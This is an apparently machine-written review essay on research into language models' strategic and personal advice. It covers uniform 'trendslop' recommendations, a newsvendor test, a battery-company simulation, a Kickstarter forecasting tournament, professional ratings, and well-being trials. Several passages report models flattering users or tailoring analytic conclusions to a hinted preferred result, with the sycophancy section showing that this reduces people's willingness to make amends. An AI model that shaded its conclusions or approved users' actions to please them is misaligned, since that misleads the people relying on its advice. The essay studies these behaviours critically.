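Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, looked for preferences in models' strategic advice. They gave seven models seven choices that firms commonly face, each with two options. The choices included whether to make a product different from rivals' or sell a standard one, whether to use technology to help workers or replace them, and whether to put the long term or the short term first. According to Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, the models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the study ran 15,000 simulations.

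The models overwhelmingly chose differentiation, helping workers and long-term thinking. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* explains that the companies in the prompts varied, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate. Better prompts and richer company descriptions had only a limited effect, and asking for the pros and cons first often left the preference unchanged. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one. Romasanta and colleagues advise against such hybrids because they lack focus.

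The researchers attribute this preference to the training text, in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds like failure. This is plausible, since the models seem to choose the more attractive word. But the researchers inferred it from the pattern of answers, and the developers' later training could have strengthened or even caused the preference.

### When uniform advice is bad advice

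No firm carried out the recommendations, so the study can't show directly that they were wrong. Giving every firm the same answer can even be the best policy if the adviser knows little about the firms. Suppose that differentiation is the right strategy for 70% of firms and that the descriptions give no clue which ones. An adviser who always recommends it will be right 70% of the time, while one who recommends it to a random 70% of firms will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

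The forced choice also hides a model's level of confidence. A model that assigns an option a 55% chance of being better gives the same answer as one that assigns it 99%, and it will give that answer for every firm unless a detail in the description changes which option it rates higher. Seven models with mild preferences could therefore appear to have rigid ones.

Uniform advice is bad when the company descriptions contain facts that should change the answer. For example, if a firm makes plain cardboard boxes at the lowest cost in a market where buyers choose on price, an adviser should tell it to keep competing on price. If 30% of firms are like this one and this is clear from their descriptions, a careful adviser could be right about nearly all the firms, while a uniform one would still be right about 70%. A fairer test of the models would therefore use pairs of companies that differ in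 one such fact, with experts deciding beforehand in which direction the fact should change the recommendation. Haas and colleagues propose the same test for moral competence, using a moral fact instead of a strategic one.

Uniformity is also a bigger problem in strategy than in ethics, because a strategy's value depends on what rivals do. If a chatbot advises ten box makers to offer premium boxes and they all do, the premium market will become crowded and the cheap one will have fewer suppliers. Csaszar and colleagues, writing about the models of 2024, expected ideas to come faster but probably to cluster around those that training texts describe most often, so firms' strategies might not become more varied.

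### Which context moves the answer

Models do respond to some kinds of context. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) gave models the culture of an imaginary organization and asked them about sustainability. Models given a competitive, results-driven culture were more sceptical than those given a more cooperative one that social and financial goals go together. The differences were especially large on questions about the long and the short term.

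This seems to contradict the "trendslop" result, but a company's culture is an odd reason to change one's mind about whether green investment pays, because it reflects what managers would like to hear more than it reflects costs or customers. A model that ignored the box maker's low costs and adopted its managers' attitudes would be responding to the wrong part of the description.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested for this second fault using made-up prices for medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built the merger's effect into the data, so the correct answer was known. Fourteen models analysed the prices, sometimes with a neutral request and sometimes with a hint about the result someone hoped to see. The hint gave no information about the hospitals, so a good analyst would ignore it.

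Many of the models most likely to find the right answer under the neutral request were also among the most likely to change their conclusion after the hint. Allen and Peterson suggest that the two may be linked, because a capable analyst can both see several defensible ways to treat the data and guess which conclusion the client wants. Not all fourteen models fit this pattern, and analysing a data set differs from advising a firm. But managers routinely mention what they or their board would prefer when they ask for advice, and the result suggests that even the most capable model may tailor its advice to those preferences.

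### A problem with a best answer

Some business decisions have a best answer that anyone can calculate. The best known is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing how many customers will come. If unsold papers are worthless, the most profitable order is the one that covers demand on this share of days:

(price − cost) / price

Suppose a newspaper sells for $4 and any number of buyers from 1 to 100 is equally likely. If each copy costs the seller $1, the profit on a sale is 3/4 of the price and the best order is 75 copies. If each copy costs $3, the profit is 1/4 of the price and the best order is 25. People who play this game tend to order too few copies when the profit margin is high and too many when it is low, so in both cases their orders are closer to the average demand of about 50.

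*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found that language models made the same mistake. The models also chased demand more strongly than people did, ordering more after a busy day and less after a quiet one. Complex models did not reliably beat models designed for efficiency, and the researchers recommend prompts with explicit rules.

The formula was almost certainly in the models' training text, but a model can know a principle and still fail to apply it when the question is posed as a story about a shop. This is a reason for caution about models' advice in general, though in this case a manager can at least check the order with a calculator.

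### Running a battery company

Most strategic decisions have no formula, but a simulation can score their results. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, used Back Bay Battery, a business school simulation for teaching innovation. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one that brings in the rest. Early spending on the new technology pays off late or not at all.

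The researchers connected 34 models to the simulation and disguised the names to keep the models from recognizing the exercise and recalling someone's solution. The score combined total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end. They compared the models' results with those of 249 MBA students at an American business school.

Scores rose from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 and then fell. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. The later models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below that average, though they do better on most other tests. They earned high profits from the old technology but spent too little on the new one to get a high score.

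The fall depends partly on how the three results are weighted. For example, a cautious player might score 90 for profit, 60 for revenue and 20 for the new technology, while a balanced one scores 70, 65 and 60. With equal weights, the balanced player wins by 65 to 57. If profit counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each, the cautious player wins by 75 to 68. A company's owners might sensibly prefer either. Clayton Christensen, one of the simulation's creators, was famous for arguing that successful firms fail by neglecting new technologies, so unsurprisingly the simulation penalizes such neglect.

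Even so, the newer models seem to act against their own advice. GPT-5 was among the models that told companies to put the long term first, but when it ran a company itself, it concentrated on the business that was already making money. A manager may therefore get opposite strategies from GPT-5 by asking for a general principle and by asking it to allocate next year's budget. Similarly, the models' answers to questionnaires about moral values poorly predicted the advice they gave on dilemmas.

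### A chief executive with four advisers

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model plays a chief executive who moves capital between a company's units. It receives conflicting recommendations from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom knows something the others don't. One model plays all the roles in a single pass, with no debate between separate agents.

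A program scores each plan by fixed rules that check whether the plan is feasible, weighs the advisers' concerns, accounts for earlier decisions and moves a suitable amount of money. Several strategies are acceptable in most scenarios, such as an aggressive push for growth or a gradual rebalancing.

| Model | Overall score | Feasible plans (of 13) | Score on the "adversarial" scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
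| Gemma 4 27B | 74 | 13 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72 | 13 | 76 |
| Qwen-Plus | 67 | 12 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66 | 11 | 39 |
| Nemotron 9B | 64 | 11 | 86 |

All five models did best on feasibility and worst on judging how bold to be. Dai and colleagues report that models that engage more deeply with the advisers' conflicting views tend to act less decisively. The average scores don't show this trade-off, since the two models that scored highest on weighing those views also scored highest on boldness. But the boldness score measures whether a model is appropriately bold, so a model could act less decisively and still score well.

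The ranking is fragile. Nemotron came last overall but nearly first on the adversarial scenarios, which the researchers designed to have the strongest conflicts. Each model attempted each scenario once, and with 13 scenarios in four categories, one lucky plan can change a category's average a lot. Although the researchers call the models "frontier," most are small. Like a moral rubric, the rules measure how well a plan fits the designers' idea of good management. That idea rests partly on McKinsey's analysis of 1,600 firms, which found that firms that moved more capital between units created more value, but successful firms may have had more good places to move it.

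### Forecasting before anyone knows

Market results can provide a standard for strategic advice that doesn't depend on a designer's rules or an investor's taste. But a model asked about a product from 2019 may be remembering what happened rather than judging the product's prospects.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft from February 2026, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde asked models and people to predict which projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. They chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the training data of every tested model ended and were still collecting money, so no model could have memorized the outcomes. They collected all predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before the results were known.

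GPT-5 turned each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words, leaving out the sum raised so far and backers' comments. Each of 19 models then compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. The model wrote an analysis of the two projects before choosing one. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by the number of comparisons they won.

The human forecasts came from 346 American managers, recruited online, and three investors with MBA training. Each manager made three comparisons, and the researchers built one ranking from all their answers. The investors ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without any technology. Managers could win up to $100 for accurate forecasts, and investors up to $400.

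| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | below 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by a forecaster's five favourites with the money raised by the five most successful projects. (The draft's introduction gives the best investor's share of correct pairs as about 60%, but 67% is the figure in the results and fits the correlation better.)

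Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, and the GPT-5 models mostly came close, between 0.67 and 0.71. Some of Gemini's lead is bound to be luck, because it was picked as the best of 19 models after the results were in. But the average correlation across all 19 models was 0.51, which is also above the best investor's. A repeat with 26 new projects and no human participants gave somewhat lower correlations, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

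Several details weaken the comparison with experts. The difference between Gemini and the best investor wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), although the researchers say in their draft that the tests confirm the models' lead. Three investors are too few to represent the profession, and these were current students or recent graduates, although they had worked in fields such as venture capital and consulting. They also had to rank all 30 projects at once, a method the researchers call error-prone when they explain why the models compared pairs. The investors might have done better with 870 careful comparisons, though that would have cost more than $400. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, so a model had already selected the facts about each project.

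The managers' ranking was barely better than guessing overall, yet their five favourites raised 85% as much as the true top five (last column of the table), a share close to those of the better models. This can happen because the money was spread so unevenly. One project raised nearly $482,000, more than a third of the total for all 30, while another raised $10. A forecaster who finds the few big successes but confuses the rest will get an excellent return despite a poor correlation, and the return matters more to an investor.

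Combining people with models didn't help. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a score of 0.67, below Gemini alone, because the investor's weaker ranking pulled the average down. The researchers conclude that adding a human check at the end can make a good forecast worse. That may be right when everyone reads the same 500-word summary, but a manager who has met the founders knows something the summary leaves out, and nobody in the experiment could use such knowledge.

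### Three different tasks

These results conflict if strategy is a single skill. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best at forecasting which ventures would raise money, but scored below the average MBA student in the battery simulation. Claude Sonnet 4 beat the students in the simulation, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were near the bottom of the models in the forecasting tournament. The results probably differ because the studies set different tasks.

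| Task | What the adviser has to do | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a described set | Say which of two ventures will raise more | Money raised | Leading models beat the people tested |
| Playing a game | Divide a budget over eight periods | Fixed score | Some early-2025 models beat the students' average, later ones fell below it |
| Proposing a strategy for one firm | Choose a direction that suits its situation | None so far except opinion and variety | High ratings, but nearly the same choices for every firm |

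Language models are well suited to picking from a set. Kickstarter results depend on what thousands of backers like, and a model trained on a huge amount of ordinary people's writing may predict that well. The "cultural average" that Appiah saw in GPT-4's moral advice would be an advantage here. Asking for 870 comparisons also reduces the effect of the inconsistency that Doshi's group found in single answers.

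In a game, the player's choices in one period change what is possible in the next, and the player has to accept lower profits now for a reward that may not come. A model can be good at judging a finished plan and still manage a budget badly.

An adviser proposing a strategy has to come up with the options or work out which of two given labels fits the case. A sense of what is typical can mislead the adviser here. McBride (2026) calls language models "mean articulation machines" because they are sensitive to how often things appear in their training data, which would explain why the models recommended what many business articles recommend. Some strategy scholars go further and argue that a firm gains an advantage from a new theory about its market, which few texts would contain yet.

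The tournament doesn't settle that argument. Csaszar and colleagues think repetition alone can't easily explain the models' success with ventures they had never seen. But they concede that Kickstarter may not require much theory, since the information came in a standard form and the results arrived within weeks. The ventures were also of a familiar type, and the models didn't have to invent any of them.

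To test properly whether a model's advice works, researchers have to choose at random which firms receive it and then measure the outcomes, as Otis and colleagues (2023) did in their study of AI mentoring for small businesses. A model's reply usually contains several suggestions, some sound and some not, so the results also depend on which ones the owner chooses and how well they carry them out.

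## Whether people are better off for following everyday advice

The effect of personal advice also depends on what the person does with it. If a chatbot convinces the man with the trust fund to confess, he may still put it off for a year or blurt it out at a bad moment, and the marriage may end either way. Some researchers have gone beyond ratings and asked people whether they would act on a model's advice. A few have asked people weeks later whether they had followed it and how they were feeling.

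### Ratings by people who advise others for a living

Most raters in the earlier studies had no particular experience of giving advice. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 161 people who said they worked as teachers, career coaches, therapists, personal trainers or human resources staff, or in similar jobs. The problems came from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about building self-discipline with more than two million members. For each of 50 posts, the researchers took the highest-scoring comment and another from near the top of the thread, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a reply. They included GPT-4o, the older model, because many users had publicly asked OpenAI to bring it back after GPT-5 came out.

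Each professional read two posts and four replies to each, without knowing who had written the replies. They rated every reply from 1 to 7 on whether it was likely to be effective, clear and thorough, supportive and respectful, and tailored to the person's situation. They also rated whether it seemed more concerned with pleasing the person than with objective guidance, and whether they would go back to the same adviser with another problem. Then they ranked the four replies to each post twice, once by overall effectiveness and once by how much good each would do if the person followed it for several months.

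The professionals rated both models' replies above both Reddit comments on effectiveness, warmth and willingness to seek advice again, and ranked them higher overall. The models' lead grew when the professionals considered the long run. They labeled the models' replies as machine-written much more often than the human comments, about one in five of which they mislabeled, but they still preferred the models' replies.

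GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks needn't improve advice. These small differences are weak support for that conclusion, since neither ranking showed a significant gap between the two models and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The results do support the more modest claim that GPT-5 wasn't clearly the better adviser.

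The human advice was also weaker than in the studies of advice columns. Popular forum comments are written by unpaid strangers, and in the half of the posts for which Kumar and colleagues report lengths, the top comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies 191. Some of the threads may also have been in the models' training data. The researchers repeated the comparison between GPT-4o and the top comment on 20 posts from November 2025 and got the same pattern, but this time the raters were three of the paper's authors.

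### Polishing the human advice

A follow-up study in the same paper tested whether the models' advantage lay in style or in content that could be transferred. For 25 of the posts, a language model revised both GPT-4o's reply and the top Reddit comment. It revised each text twice, once by looking for gaps and filling them itself, and once by following suggestions from the professionals in the first study, who had each named one thing they would change in every reply. Another 49 people with the same kinds of jobs then rated and ranked the results.

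The Reddit comment that the model revised by itself ranked highest for overall effectiveness. GPT-4o's reply, also revised without the professionals' help, ranked highest for long-term benefit. The Reddit comment revised according to the professionals' suggestions ranked last on both.

Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that a light polish can make human advice competitive, but the model, which they had told to make minimal edits, turned comments of 113 words into replies averaging 317. The version that followed the professionals' suggestions averaged 120 words and lost. The longer replies may have contained more useful advice, or these raters may have been as impressed by length as anyone else. The professionals' suggestions did make the replies less sycophantic, but the next group of professionals apparently didn't value that enough to rank them higher.

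### What professional raters can and can't see

Counsellors and teachers have watched people try to follow advice, so they might notice when nobody would keep up a sensible-looking plan for more than a week. This gives them an advantage over most lay raters and makes the ranking by long-term benefit more interesting than another score for usefulness. But the ranking is a forecast, and nobody checked it against what happened to the people who wrote the posts. Kumar and colleagues also concede that their "experts" may not technically be experts. The raters reported their own occupations, and a typical session of two posts and eight replies took 21 minutes.

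Comparing a model's advice with people's can't reveal a fault that both share. According to the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), people and chatbots are both far more likely to suggest adding activities than cutting back. If a friend tells an overwhelmed person to start journaling and a chatbot suggests yoga, a rater can pick the better suggestion without noticing that the person needed to drop something.

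Professional and lay ratings sometimes agree. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two of the chatbots followed a structured plan, and the third had only minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the structured conversations more comprehensive, better matched to each patient's health, and about equally safe. Users of the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered the survey right after the conversation, so it can't show whether their appointments went any better.

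### Acting on a chatbot's legal advice

Willingness to act on advice is closer to its consequences than a quality score is. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, describes three experiments with laypeople. In the first, participants read advice on traffic, planning and property law from ChatGPT-4o or lawyers and said how willing they would be to act on it. They were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice when they didn't know the source, and a second experiment confirmed this. When they did know the source, there was no significant difference.

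The third experiment tested whether people could tell the two kinds of advice apart. They could, with an AUC of 0.59. This means that someone who sees one text of each kind will rate the machine's as the more machine-like about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Knowing the source removed ChatGPT's advantage but didn't put it at a disadvantage, which is similar to what Meincke and colleagues found with Appiah's column. The result is more troubling in law. A reader of The Ethicist can try to weigh the reasons for confessing, but most people consult a lawyer because they can't judge a legal argument themselves. If they are most willing to act on the advice that is longest or easiest to read, a clear but mistaken answer about a planning rule could cost them money. The researchers discuss length and complexity as possible influences, and warn that people may trust language models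 too much.

### Three weeks after talking to GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a trial of GPT-4o's advice that Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults, who each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that topic. Everyone then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned about eight in nine to discuss a problem in the area they had chosen, and the rest, the control group, to discuss a hobby or interest.

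About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Most people will apparently try something a chatbot suggests, or at least say they have, which makes the 75.6% less remarkable.

Giving GPT-4o the participants' personal details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing it to be more specific or to emphasize safety more made no reliable difference. People with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still did. More than 60% of participants followed advice that would be costly or hard to reverse.

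Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't rely on a chatbot less when more is at stake. That would be a mistake if the advice were often bad, but by the researchers' measure it seldom was in this trial. They had trained a small language model to catch harmful advice before participants saw it and have GPT-4o write a new reply. A later check found that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter, which ordinary users of GPT-4o didn't have.

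To train the filter, the researchers hired licensed clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors to grade about 6,700 pieces of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), using written rubrics. The graders' agreement was low, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the field. The researchers then discarded the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples. Given this much disagreement among qualified people, one professional's verdict on whether a reply is harmful is weak evidence by itself.

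### No better than talking about a hobby

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as anxiety, sleep and mood at work, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had gained 0.09 less than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better for those who had discussed a problem. Both groups were roughly back where they had started. On average, they also gave the same answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

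This null result is much more informative than the one from the Wharton expert panel. If a unit on the scale is close to one standard deviation, as it usually is for such scores, then even at the top of the interval, a random person from the advice group would be doing better than a random person from the hobby group only about 51% of the time. So the two conversations very probably had nearly the same effect on general well-being.

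The title's claim that advice "does not improve their well-being" goes further than the trial's evidence. Every participant talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether people would have done better with advice from a friend or counsellor, or worse with none. A single conversation about a CV is also unlikely to change a score that covers sleep, anxiety and social life, however good the advice is.

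Feeling better can also differ from being better off. Three weeks after confessing, the man with the trust fund might be sleeping on a friend's sofa and score badly on all ten questionnaires, but in five years he might be glad he told the truth. His spouse might be glad much sooner, but the trial measured only the well-being of the person who asked for advice.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. In the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who ignored them, by 0.17, so the first difference is weak evidence that the advice worked. People who are ready to make changes may follow any advice and feel better anyway, and some may report both to please the researchers.

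The trial's results on harm were reassuring. In every group, 6% to 8% of people crossed the threshold for likely depression or anxiety between the first session and the last, whatever they had talked about. But the trial tested one short, filtered conversation in the general population, so this result doesn't cover people in a crisis who talk to a chatbot every night.

### Being told that you were right

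Luettgau and colleagues tested ordinary advice, while Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested advice that takes the asker's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, reports that people liked this advice more but then behaved, or intended to behave, less well. The study first found that eleven models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

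Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how this kind of reply affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had said the poster wasn't in the wrong. Half read a reply based on GPT-4o's original answer. The other half read a reply that GPT-4o had rewritten to blame the poster, using the Reddit comment's arguments in its own style.

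In the third experiment of the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, such as one in which they had excluded someone, with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told one version of GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," and the other to treat them as the opposite. Participants learned about these instructions only at the end.

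The table shows how much the approving replies changed people's answers compared with the disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Answer | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, named source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
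| Willing to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The published percentages imply that willingness to make amends fell from about 5.2 to 3.7 in the first experiment and from about 4.9 to 4.4 in the live chats. People who were told they were right about a real quarrel were therefore still somewhat inclined to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving reply.

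Here participants clearly gave higher ratings to the approving reply, though it was less beneficial. By the forum's standard, the people in the imagined conflicts were at fault, so that reply gave the wrong verdict. Both replies were written in much the same style, so the quality of the prose can't explain the difference in ratings. A reply can also earn a higher score just by agreeing with the reader.

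This makes studies that compare a model with a columnist harder to interpret. Approval raised the quality rating by 0.46 to 0.90 points, several times GPT-4's lead over Appiah in the Wharton pilot, which also used a seven-point scale. GPT-4's whole lead could therefore come from being slightly more willing than Appiah to take the letter writer's side. Nobody has scored the two sets of replies for approval.

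Nothing the researchers varied reduced the effect of approving replies. These replies changed how right people felt by the same amount whether the tone was warm and friendly or neutral and machine-like. Participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated it higher than those who believed it came from an AI, but approving replies swayed both groups equally. Many participants described the approving GPT-4o as "objective" or "fair." Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which may explain their effect.

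### What the disapproving version was told

The live experiment has a weakness that the imagined conflicts mostly avoid. Nobody knows who was in the right in the participants' own quarrels, but the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to tell everyone that they were in the wrong. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, so that version gave them bad advice, and an apology they felt pushed into making wasn't a benefit.

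There was also no neutral version, so the table can't show how much of each difference came from approval raising people's confidence and how much from disapproval lowering it. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Even if so, the results compare two extremes, while someone choosing between a chatbot and a friend is usually choosing between milder versions of both. The researchers did check that their approving GPT-4o sided with users about as often as the commercial models did, so at least that extreme is realistic.

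In these experiments, the researchers recorded only people's intentions, within minutes. They didn't find out whether anyone actually apologized or whether the friendship recovered.

### Trials with newer models

Some trials from 2026 did find benefits, mostly from chatbots designed for one purpose. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested *overit*, an app that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that they appear to have developed. In a conversation of about 20 minutes, the app asks what happened, looks for a belief such as "I'll never find love again," questions the evidence for it and helps the user find another interpretation. A second call to the model checks whether the conversation has challenged the belief. The researchers added this step because they expected that a model trying to comfort and challenge someone at once would only comfort them.

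One study assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup either to a chatbot app or to a survey without a chatbot. After a week, scores on a questionnaire about breakup distress had fallen by 9.2 points among app users and 3.7 among the others, a large effect for one conversation (0.70 standard deviations). After about a month, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, so the app users had kept their gains but the others had partly caught up.

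The third of participants who didn't complete the one-week questionnaire may have included people who found the app useless, although the two groups lost similar shares. The control group is a bigger problem, because its members knew that they had only filled in a survey, while the app users had told their story, received attention and seen a "breakup recovery score." Luettgau and colleagues gave their control group a pleasant conversation with the same model, which makes a benefit much harder to show. If Menzel and colleagues had done the same, they might have found a smaller benefit. The British trial might have found a short-lived benefit if its control group had only answered questions.

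Students benefited from another purpose-built tool, the Flourish app, in a randomized trial at several universities. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) calls the evidence preliminary and presents the app as a way to maintain well-being, not as a replacement for treatment. When the researchers asked what using it was like, 58% of participants mentioned better overall well-being without being prompted. That is encouraging, but people gave similar answers about GPT-4o's suggestions for their hobbies.

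Trials that randomly assign people to use general chatbots may miss some of the benefit. In a 28-day trial, researchers told some participants to talk to ChatGPT every day about set personal topics, others to discuss impersonal ones, and others to discuss whatever they liked. They classed 43% of the conversations in the personal group as emotional support, but fewer than 10% in the group with a free choice. The full title of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) adds that such support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. If support is better only when chosen, trials that assign people a personal conversation will underestimate what chatbots do for those who seek one out. Comparing those people with everyone else wouldn't settle the question, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

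In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had access to the earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire. In all three groups, people found the chatbot more useful and more competent each day and became more inclined to take its advice, but they didn't find its replies any more appropriate. People may therefore rate a chatbot as more useful partly because they have become used to it.

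By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The first two groups had also become less comfortable asking people than before the study, but the group with the profiles hadn't. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems too machine-like to be mistaken for a human adviser. This explanation doesn't fit the first group well, because its chatbot kept no memory from one day to the next and was surely no more humanlike. Every group used a chatbot, so the decline could also have come from five days of thinking about difficult relationships. The researchers didn't measure whether those relationships got better or worse.
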